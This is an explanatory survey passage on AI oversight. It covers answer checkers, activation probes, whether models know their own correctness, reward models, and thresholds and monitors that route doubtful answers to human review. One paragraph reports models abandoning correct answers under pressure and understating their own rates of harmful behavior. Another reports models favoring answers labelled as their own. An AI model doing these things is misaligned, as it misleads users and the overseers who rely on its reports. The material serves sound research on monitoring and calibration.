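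An assessor could do better by updating its forecast as the work proceeds. In the example, an agent with 99% reliability that has completed the first 50 steps correctly has a 61% chance of finishing, up from 37% at the start. However, someone has to check that those 50 steps were correct before the assessor can use the higher figure.

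## Judging an answer that has been given

An answer checker is given the answer as well as the question, so it can detect signs of error that an assessor can't, such as a mistake in the working or a conflict with what it has learned about the subject.

### One checker for eight models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao and colleagues trained one language model to check the answers of eight, using this procedure:

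1. Eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the same questions from MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. Each wrote a full response, with an average length of 198 tokens.
2. A language model with access to the right answers graded every response. Each record consists of a question, a response and the resulting label.
3. The researchers turned each record into a prompt that names the answering model, gives the question and the response, and asks whether the response is correct. The label follows as a single word, "yes" or "no".
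4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and itself one of the eight, on about 10,000 records from each model. Only the final word counted toward the training loss.
5. To check a new answer, they gave the fine-tuned model the same prompt without the label and took the probability of "yes" as the score.

They tested the checker on about 3,500 other questions, none of which appeared in any model's training records.

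The table compares this checker with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and with Qwen3-8B trained only on the records of the model it checks. Each cell gives AUROC, with expected calibration error (ECE) in parentheses.

| Model being checked | Its own confidence | Checker trained on its records only | Checker trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|---|
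| Llama3-70B | 0.584 (0.200) | 0.803 (0.029) | 0.849 (0.025) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 (0.042) | 0.853 (0.026) | 0.876 (0.017) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 (0.074) | 0.876 (0.022) | 0.877 (0.029) |

The combined checker was trained on answers from eight models. Its average AUROC on those models was 0.866, against 0.825 for the single-model checkers, and it scored higher on all eight. It was not trained on answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, but it did about as well on them as a checker that was, or better.

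Some of that lead came from longer training, because each single-model checker had only an eighth as many training records. When the researchers trained both kinds of checker until they began to overfit, the gap for Llama3.1-8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018.

The improvement in accuracy looks small. The combined checker was right about Gemma3-27B's answers 83.6% of the time, while predicting that every answer was correct would be right 78.8% of the time. But how well a checker ranks answers matters more to users who can reject some of them. With an error limit of 5%, the combined checker increased the share of answers users could accept by 30.0 percentage points over Llama3-70B's own confidence and by 10.8 points over a single-model checker.

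Updating a checker for Qwen2.5-7B after every record during training, instead of after every 16, raised the checker's accuracy from 79.2% to 81.0%. It also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.025 to 0.146, which would make the scores useless for setting an error limit without recalibration.

People who can't fine-tune a model can put past records in the prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar records for each question and asked it to reason about the answer and state the probability that it was correct. On Gemma3-27B's answers, this method was almost as accurate as the combined checker, at 83.3%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.796 against 0.865, and its ECE was 0.119. It also took about 20 times as long per answer.

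### What each kind of information adds

To find out what information the checker relies on, the researchers trained versions that received less of it. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether Llama3.1-8B answered correctly.

| What the checker sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's records | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| The question and the chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
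| The question and the full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A checker given no information would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the question contributes the most. Records from other models help even here, because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models. In ten of the exam's subjects, the standard deviation of the eight models' accuracies was less than five percentage points.

Seeing the chosen letter lets the checker compare it with the answer it would favor. Seeing the full response adds another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to wording, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". Wording is probably only part of the explanation, since a full response also contains reasoning that the checker can search for mistakes.

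The name of the answering model added little. When the combined checker saw only the question and the letter, removing the name lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 and its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The researchers withheld the full responses in this test because a checker might recognize a model by its style. The name should help more on questions too hard for the checker, where the checker has to rely on the system's past success with similar questions.

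A checker's accuracy depends heavily on its own knowledge. Gemma3-4B, trained to check its own answers, judged them correctly 68.7% of the time, while Gemma3-27B judged the same answers correctly 83.1% of the time. When Gemma3-4B checked Gemma3-27B's answers, its verdicts were right 79.4% of the time, barely better than always answering "yes". A checker with the same misconceptions as the system will also tend to approve the resulting mistakes.

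A second model can help judge an answer even without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) runs the answer through another model and measures how low a probability that model assigns to each token. This takes a single pass through the text because the second model doesn't generate anything. The method targets confident errors, which the answering model's own confidence can't reveal. But the resulting score isn't a probability of error, so setting an error limit still requires some labels.

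### New kinds of questions

The combined checker transferred less well to new questions than to new models. Xiao and colleagues took the version trained on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with no answer choices. Its AUROC was 0.896, within 0.001 of that of a checker trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA checker. If its scores were all too high by about that much, about 15% of answers scored around 0.95 would be wrong, rather than the expected 5%.

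Because the ranking had carried over and only the scale was wrong, the researchers could recalibrate the scores. Using 5% of the TriviaQA records, or about 700 labeled answers, they fitted a smooth curve from the checker's scores to the observed share of right answers. This lowered the ECE to 0.031 and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching that of the checker trained on TriviaQA. An operator who moves a checker to a new kind of work may need only a modest number of new labels if the ranking still holds, though checking the ranking also takes labels.

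Training on both collections at once improved the ranking on each, but for Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA it raised the ECE from 0.029 to 0.046. Combining records also helped in translating questions into database queries, where the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.838 with a single-model checker to 0.891 with one trained on six models. These results may not apply to long pieces of work by current agents, because all the models tested are from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks have answers that are easy to grade.

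### Reading the model's activations

To train a probe on a language model, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations *h* at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe is then a logistic regression,

*c* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w** · *h* + *b*)),

with one weight in **w** for each number in *h*. For Gemma-2-2b, a small model, *h* has 2,304 numbers. A probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed *h*, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. If it reads the last token of the question, it is a kind of assessor. If it reads the end of the answer, it is an answer checker.

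Probes can succeed by using shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe may learn to detect length, and it will fail on questions where longer answers are not more likely to be wrong. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appears equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so the probe can't predict the label from length alone.

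They trained probes on TriviaQA for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested them on two other question sets. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b, the new probe raised AUROC on one of the other sets from 0.654 to 0.745, but the ordinary probe was slightly better on TriviaQA, at 0.769 against 0.759. This pattern would be expected if ordinary probes use shortcuts that work only on familiar questions.

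The new labels don't completely rule out shortcuts. A probe can combine length with the added word and learn that "False" is usually correct after a long answer. A linear probe can't easily form that combination, but a small neural network can, and Bhandari and colleagues got their best results with small neural networks. The probes trained on the new labels also read different tokens from those trained on the old ones, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Even the better probes reached only 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a collection of questions about obscure subjects. Some of the responses graded as wrong there were requests for clarification.

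Probes for truthfulness in general can also fail on kinds of data they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for linear probes tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on one type of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Training on all the kinds together gave high AUROCs on each of them.

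Many probes also work largely by recognizing hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting activations. On three collections of factual questions, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. On simple arithmetic word problems they fell to chance, since nouns like "savings account" don't reveal how hard the calculation is.

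*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this more directly by measuring what activations add once the question's difficulty is known. Early in a model's reasoning, they added little to predictions across different questions, but they still helped distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

### Does a model have inside information about its own correctness?

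Asking a model whether its own answers are correct makes most sense if it has information that outsiders lack. A person who guesses on an exam knows it was a guess, and a language model's activations might contain a similar signal. To test this, researchers compare how well a model predicts its own correctness with how well another model predicts it.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. The table gives the AUROCs.

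| Predictor | Llama3-70B's correctness | Qwen2.5-72B's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, from the question | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, from the question | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B, from question and answer | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, from question and answer | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen2.5-72B was a better predictor than Llama3-70B in every column, even for Llama's own answers, probably because it is better at the material. It scored 83.5% on the exam, compared with 78.3% for Llama. If the models had inside information about their own correctness, Qwen's lead should be larger when predicting its own correctness than when predicting Llama's. This was true when the predictors saw only the question, with a lead of 0.031 for Qwen's correctness and 0.006 for Llama's. When they also saw the answers, Qwen's lead was smaller for its own correctness (0.054) than for Llama's (0.087).

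Fine-tuning might have disturbed any inside information the models had, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without training them. Mistral-7B scored an AUROC of 0.633 when judging its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.844 on the same answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, and its lowest score was on its own answers. The researchers concluded that models have little or no special knowledge of whether their own answers are correct.

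Ashuach and colleagues objected that such tests can miss inside information because models often get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B agree in this sense on 800 of 1,000 questions. A probe that reads B's activations and perfectly predicts whether B will be right also predicts A's correctness on those 800, although it has no information about A. Suppose also that a probe on A's own activations is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. Both probes are right about A on 800 questions, so the test shows no advantage for using A's own activations. But on the 200 questions where only one of the models is right, the probe on A correctly predicts A's correctness 160 times, and the probe on B never does.

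They therefore trained probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. The probes used the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at the end of the question. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's did in all nine combinations of model and question collection, but on mathematics they had no advantage.

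The researchers' figure of about 5% for the factual gap is a share of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the statistically significant gaps in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The largest, for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, was 6.8% of the remaining distance, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53. These figures are averages over layers, and the gap at the best layer was 0.081. Even so, a probe with an AUROC below 0.6 can't identify many errors.

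The way the questions were selected also makes the gap look bigger than it would be in practice. The subset consists of the questions on which the other model's success is a misleading guide, as the example of A and B shows. On the full set of questions, only Gemma's own activations had a significant advantage. They were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just be more informative in general.

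The contrast between facts and mathematics is still good evidence that the factual gap is real. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The gap was also close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it reflects whether the model retrieved the fact. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Inside information seems to exist for factual recall, but on an ordinary mix of questions it helps less than a checker with more knowledge of the subject.

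Telling a model that an answer is its own can make its judgment worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave higher confidence to answers presented as theirs than to answers presented as the user's. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's.

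### Predicting behavior is a different task

Researchers also disagree about whether models can predict their own behavior, a task closer to that of a surrogate model. A model that always answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney could predict that answer perfectly and still wrongly judge it correct, so evidence that models can predict their answers doesn't show that they can judge them, or the reverse. The evidence on predicting behavior is also divided, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "mixed".

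*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for inside information. In the study, 18 models made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would judge a slightly different case. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation.

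The researchers then replaced the model's own explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. These were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and across five families the loss was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from models having access to their own written reasoning, but there was also a difference in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't reason before answering.

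Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a change to a prompt, such as renaming the parameters in code the model had misread, would alter a model's behavior. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of its own behavior and, separately, on as many examples of the other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

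Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage with the same two models on the narrower question of whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the behaviors are more varied.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models had seen the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their measured behavior. When the same models predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28. A model's behavior correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behavior when the questions were about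 themselves.

One of their nine tests concerned correctness, asking for a model's accuracy in different exam subjects. A model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with its results, compared with 0.83 for the average measured accuracy of the other models. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing in a test like that. The same difficulty led Ashuach and colleagues to look at disagreements.

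A convincing test must also exclude clues in the question. Some studies derived labels from a model's activations and counted the model's ability to predict them as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers given only the input text's embeddings predicted the labels at least as well. When they used arbitrary labels that couldn't be inferred from the text's meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

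### Reward models and prompted judges

Reward models and prompted judges also score answers, and people often use them as if they were answer checkers. A reward model supplies the score that another model learns to increase during training. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers.

| | What it learns from | What its score means | Does it know which system answered? |
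|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Records of right and wrong answers | The probability that the answer is right | Often |
| Reward model trained on preferences | People's choices between two answers to the same prompt | How the answer compares with others to that prompt | No |
| Reward model trained on outcomes | Right-or-wrong labels, for a whole answer or for each step | The expected reward | No |
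| Prompted judge | No special training | Whatever the instructions ask for | Usually not |

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is the reward. Rewards of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do rewards of 13 and 11. Because only the difference matters, training does not fix the overall level of the rewards for each prompt. A wrong answer to one question may have a reward of 11 while a right answer to another has a reward of 3, so no single cutoff can separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. People may also prefer a wrong answer to a right one because it is better written.

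A reward model trained on outcomes is much closer to an answer checker, since both learn from correctness labels. The main remaining difference is whether the score should depend on which system wrote the answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reward model's score shouldn't, because an answer shouldn't be rewarded just for coming from a model that is usually right. For oversight, an answer checker can legitimately use that information. Suppose a system has solved 10% of the geometry problems it has been given, and the grader can't follow the proofs. A reward model or judge could only guess, while a checker with the system's record could give each new proof a score of about 0.1.

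Prompted judges need no labels, but their scores are unreliable as probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes them as badly overconfident when their scores are taken from token probabilities, and as sensitive to the order of the options. In the tests on Gemma3-27B's exam answers, Qwen3-32B stated probabilities as a prompted judge, without seeing past records. Its ECE was 0.166, compared with 0.029 for the smaller model trained as a checker.

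*Calibrated Decision Rewards* argues that rewards should be calibrated too, which would make them comparable across prompts, as a checker's scores are. Calibration is harder during training than when overseeing a finished system, because it has to hold while the model producing the answers keeps changing.

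## Turning the prediction into an oversight decision

A correctness predictor may give an answer a 90% chance of being right, but somebody still has to decide whether 90% is good enough. An oversight layer combines the predictor with a rule that assigns an action to each score. The best rule depends on how much harm mistakes do, how much effort checking takes, and how often the person or system doing the checking is right.

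### The possible actions

| Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept the answer | It is very likely right, or a mistake would be cheap |
| Reject it and do without | There is a safe way to carry on with no answer |
| Ask a person | The person is enough of an improvement on this case to justify the cost |
| Pass the case to another system | A better system is available and costs less than a person |
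| Try again | The new attempt will have new information, such as a sharper X-ray |

Rejection helps only if the rest of the system can handle a missing answer. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection as exchanging unpredictable failures for predictable ones. A car can brake when it gets no usable output from its pedestrian detector, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need some other way to tolerate missing output.

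The response can also be gradual. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added haze and blur to pictures of road signs and measured how often a sign-reading program was right at each level. They trained a monitor to recognize these levels. In their example, a car drives normally when the program's accuracy is above 70%, slows down to gather more images when it is between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person when it is below 40%. The training labels describe whole sets of equally degraded pictures, so the monitor estimates how reliable the program is in the current conditions. It isn't designed to detect whether the program has misread a particular sign.

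### Chow's rule

Suppose that reviewing an answer costs 5, accepting a wrong one costs 100, and the reviewer is always right. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 100(1 − *p*) on average and reviewing it costs 5. Accepting is cheaper when *p* is above 0.95. With a review cost *R* and an error cost *E*, the rule is to accept when

*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits this result to a 1957 paper by Chow. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94 lets through 200 more answers, about 11 of them are wrong, because each has a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong. An operator can do this calculation without new labels, as long as the scores are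 calibrated.

The same rule gives different thresholds for different kinds of mistake. If missing a case of pneumonia costs 500 and treating a healthy patient costs 50, the hospital should accept "clear" only at 0.99 or above but can accept "pneumonia" at 0.90.

Often nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake, or measure it in the same units as the reviewers' time. The hospital might instead set a maximum error rate among accepted answers, or limit how many answers go to review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy in all these cases is to accept every answer whose expected loss is below some threshold and reject every answer above it. Only the threshold and the treatment of answers exactly on it differ.

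Their result also shows when calibration matters. A hospital that can review 100 films a day only needs to know which 100 are most doubtful, so a predictor that ranks films correctly is enough, even if all its scores are too high. Chow's rule, however, compares the score with a ratio of costs, so the score must be a calibrated probability.

When the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold may no longer be best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues this about Chow's rule and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a predictor's scores are accurate for "pneumonia" but too high for "clear", so "clear" diagnoses scored 0.95 are right only 90% of the time. Raising only the "clear" threshold compensates for this without sending more pneumonia diagnoses to review.

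### When the reviewer can be wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less valuable. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, a review costs *R* + (1 − *h*)*E* on average, and the rule becomes to accept when

*p* ≥ *h* − *R*/*E*.

With the same costs of 5 and 100, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92 for a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, and to 0.85 for one who is right 90% of the time. If reviews were free, the rule would be to use the system's answer or the reviewer's, whichever was more likely to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case.

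The decision should use the reviewer's accuracy on the kind of case in question, because cases that are hard for a program are often hard for people too. Take the blurred X-rays from earlier, on which the program is right 60% of the time. If a radiologist reading the same films is right 64% of the time, a review saves 4 on average but costs 5, so it isn't worth doing. If a new X-ray costs 20 and the program reads about 95% of sharp films correctly, the expected total cost of retaking the X-ray is 25, compared with 40 for accepting the first reading and 41 for sending it to the radiologist. A hospital that instead used the radiologist's average accuracy of, say, 97% would send every blurred film for review.

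The same comparison works when several people or systems could take the case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) derives the rule for experts who charge no fee, which is to choose the one most likely to be right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes fees, so asking an expert is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. If an error means a loss of 100, a second program that is right 93% of the time and charges 0.5 is slightly better than a radiologist who is right 97% of the time and charges 5, because the expected loss plus the fee is 7.5 for the program and 8 for the radiologist.

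Reviewers' time is also limited. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the reviewers as a queue, so the downside of sending them a case depends on how many cases are already waiting. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be too high on a busy day. The system in that model also gets its feedback from the reviewers, so it gets none on the answers it accepts without review.

Predicting when a person will do better than the program is hard. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the model choosing between them must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each does better. That can be impossible if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. A family doctor may know that one patient always has a shadow on the left lung, but the system can at best learn how accurate the doctor is on films that look like that patient's.

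Handing a case over to a person can also discard information that only the program has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a program that receives a patient's vital signs and a doctor who takes the medical history. If the diagnosis depends on both the vital signs and the history, neither the program nor the doctor can make it alone. Choosing between them doesn't help, but giving the history to the program would.

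### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. The predictor flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. People review these 170 answers, and the operator accepts the other 830, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. Reviewing 170 randomly chosen answers would catch only about 17 mistakes.

If the reviewers correct every flagged mistake, 20 errors remain out of 1,000. If they miss 10% of the flagged mistakes and overrule 2% of the correct answers that were flagged, about 30 errors remain.

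As in the earlier X-ray example, a larger share of flags are false alarms when mistakes are rarer. The table shows how this affects costs for the same predictor, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, with the same costs of 5 per review and 100 per accepted mistake. It assumes that reviewers are always right.

| Wrong answers in 10,000 | Reviews | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Cost with no reviews | Cost with the flags |
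|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 47% | 100,000 | 28,500 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 7.5% | 10,000 | 7,350 |
| 10 | 1,007 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 5,235 |

At the lowest error rate, flagging costs five times as much as accepting every answer. It is worthwhile only when more than about 0.65% of answers are wrong. At that break-even point, 5% of flagged answers are wrong, which equals the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, as Chow's rule requires. The operator could flag only the most doubtful answers, but would have to change a threshold that was chosen when mistakes were common.

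Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which a Stanford laboratory presented in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. EMM checks programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It runs five other models on the same scan and counts how many agree with the program. Depending on the count, it advises the radiologist to have more, about the same, or less confidence in the program's reading. It doesn't need access to the program's internals, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product.

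The researchers tested EMM on more than 2,900 scans with two programs, one of them a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. EMM missed a mistake by the program in 4% of cases. On scans that showed bleeding, it increased relative accuracy by up to 38% with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On scans without bleeding, the benefit depended on how common bleeding was among the patients. There was a net gain at rates typical of an emergency department, but at the lower rates typical of other hospital patients, the burden of unnecessary reviews outweighed the small improvement in accuracy. A hospital would therefore need different thresholds for different departments, even with the same scanner and program.

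### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who can't quantify the harm of a missed error or a false alarm may still want to promise that false alarms will stay below 10%. The operator could choose the threshold that flags 10% of the correct answers in a labeled sample, but it may flag a higher share of new correct answers because it was fitted to that sample.

Conformal risk control adds a correction for this. The operator collects *n* right answers that played no part in training and lists their scores. If a threshold would flag *k* of them, the operator may use it only if

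(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the chosen limit. With 99 right answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold can flag at most nine. The highest threshold that does so is the tenth-lowest score on the list. A new right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it sets off a false alarm only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The chance of that is exactly 10% if no scores are tied.

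The same method can limit the share of mistakes that the predictor misses if the threshold is set using wrong answers instead of right ones. This takes more labeled data when the system is accurate, because fewer of its answers are wrong. If 500 labeled answers include 50 wrong ones, a 5% limit allows the threshold to miss one of the 50. A 1% limit requires flagging every answer, because even a threshold that misses none of the 50 only guarantees a limit of 1/51, or about 2%.

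Limiting one of these quantities doesn't limit the others. In the example of 1,000 answers, the false-alarm rate was 10%, the share of mistakes missed was 20%, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was 2.4%. Most users care about the last figure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets a limit of that kind for a language model that grades answers, by letting the model withhold its verdict when its uncertainty is too high. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the system errs, so it can rise even if the predictor works as well as before.

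The basic guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% limit, there is a 46% chance that a particular set gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. By an exact binomial calculation, the threshold could then flag at most four of the 99 right answers, so it would also catch fewer mistakes.

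The guarantee is also an average over cases. If a tenth of the patients are infants, a 10% false-alarm rate could mean 5% for adults and 55% for infants.

The calculation's main assumption is that a new right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, which is true only if the calibration cases come from the same source as the cases in use. If a new scanner lowers the scores of right answers, more than 10% of them may fall below the old threshold. The formula would not show this, because it uses only the old scores.

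Operators can keep collecting labels while the system is in use, but this is slow if checks are too expensive to run on every answer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a method that waits until it has enough evidence to certify that its error rate is below a limit. On mathematics problems with a lenient limit of 40%, certification took about 70 rounds when the method checked every answer and 705 when it checked a random 10%. Both required about 70 checks, so checking less often made the wait about ten times as long without reducing the number of labels needed.

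### Stopping a solution partway

A language model may keep writing long after its first mistake, so a monitor that can stop it early saves computation as well as catching the error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied conformal risk control to this problem. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. After each step, another model estimated the probability that the solution was correct so far. The monitor raised an alarm the first time this estimate fell below a fixed threshold.

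A correct solution with many steps has many chances to set off a false alarm. If each of 20 steps independently had a 1% chance of setting one off, 18% of correct solutions would have at least one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm whenever any step of a correct solution fell below the threshold, and set the threshold so that the false alarm rate for whole solutions stayed within the limit.

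The monitor kept its false alarms within the set limits. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work, gives the results for a limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 80% of Mistral's wrong solutions and 75% of Claude's, and its alarms came, on average, 35% to 40% of the way through a solution. Schirmer and colleagues, describing results across a range of limits, say the alarms came about halfway through. At the 20% limit, a more complicated method that learns from the whole history of scores caught almost the same share of wrong solutions, but later.

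The guarantee on false alarms holds for both models, but the solutions that pass are much less reliable for Mistral than for Claude. If the false-alarm rate is the full 20%, then out of 1,000 solutions by Claude, the monitor stops 255, of which 75 are wrong, and 3.4% of the solutions it lets through are wrong. Out of 1,000 by Mistral, it stops 644, of which 592 are wrong, but 42% of the solutions it lets through are still wrong, which is too many for anyone to rely on them.

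The score the monitor uses matters more than the method for setting the threshold. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate checking model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the monitor caught around 50% of wrong solutions instead of over 90%, at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

Most operators would want far fewer false alarms than that. A good AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor can work under that limit, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would stop half of the successful runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a monitor for AI agents, as evidence that a monitor can rank cases well and still give no useful early warnings at low false-alarm rates.

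### Monitors for classifiers

SPROUT, a monitor built by Khokhar and colleagues, works with any classifier and needs only its inputs and output probabilities. For tabular data, it computes 11 measures of uncertainty. Some use the classifier's probabilities, some check whether the case resembles the training data, and others compare the answer with those of additional classifiers. A random forest then uses these measures to accept or reject the answer.

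Khokhar and colleagues trained this forest on the results of nine classifiers on 26 datasets, more than 13 million cases in all, and tested it on other datasets. The forest takes only the 11 measures as input, so engineers can reuse it on a new problem without retraining it, but they still have to train the additional classifiers on the new data.

SPROUT's best result was on SDN20, a network-security dataset on which a logistic regression was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the regression's answers, and the remaining answers had no errors. On photographs of food, SPROUT reduced an image classifier's errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all cases, but it removed only a small share of the errors on pictures of flowers and faces. On another network-security dataset, it rejected about as many answers as one neural network got wrong, but many of the rejected answers were right and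 it missed many errors.

The SDN20 result may be less impressive than it looks. On tabular data, comparisons with other classifiers made up 87% of the measures' total importance to the forest. Those classifiers included boosted trees, which usually do better than logistic regression on such data. If the trees were almost always right on SDN20, replacing the logistic regression with them would have produced correct answers instead of rejections. Running the extra classifiers also makes SPROUT take four to five times as long as the original classifier alone.

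A monitor called SafetyCage gives the reviewer some material to work with besides the flag. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, tried it on handwritten digits, heart-disease records and film reviews. They chose each threshold to maximize the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

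where *TP* and *FN* are the wrong answers that the detector flags and misses, and *FP* and *TN* are the right answers that it flags and accepts. MCC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The predictor in the case of 1,000 answers has an MCC of 0.56. SafetyCage's detectors scored 0.48 on the digits, 0.45 on heart disease and 0.38 on the reviews.

On heart disease, the detector judged correctly whether the answer was right 87% of the time, but never flagging anything would have achieved 85%. The reported figures imply that it caught about half of the mistakes and that a little over half of the answers it flagged were wrong. MCC also doesn't account for how much worse a mistake is than a review, so the threshold would be the same whether a mistake was ten or a thousand times as bad.

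After flagging an answer, SafetyCage looks for possible reasons to distrust it. For a digit classified as a 5, it showed the most similar images that the network had previously misclassified as a 5. For a heart patient, it reported that the patient's age was extreme compared with the rest of the data. It also had a language model paraphrase a negative film review that the classifier had labelled positive, and the classifier changed its label for seven of the ten versions. Johnsen and colleagues offer these as illustrations and didn't test whether they help reviewers decide.

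### What people do with a score or a flag

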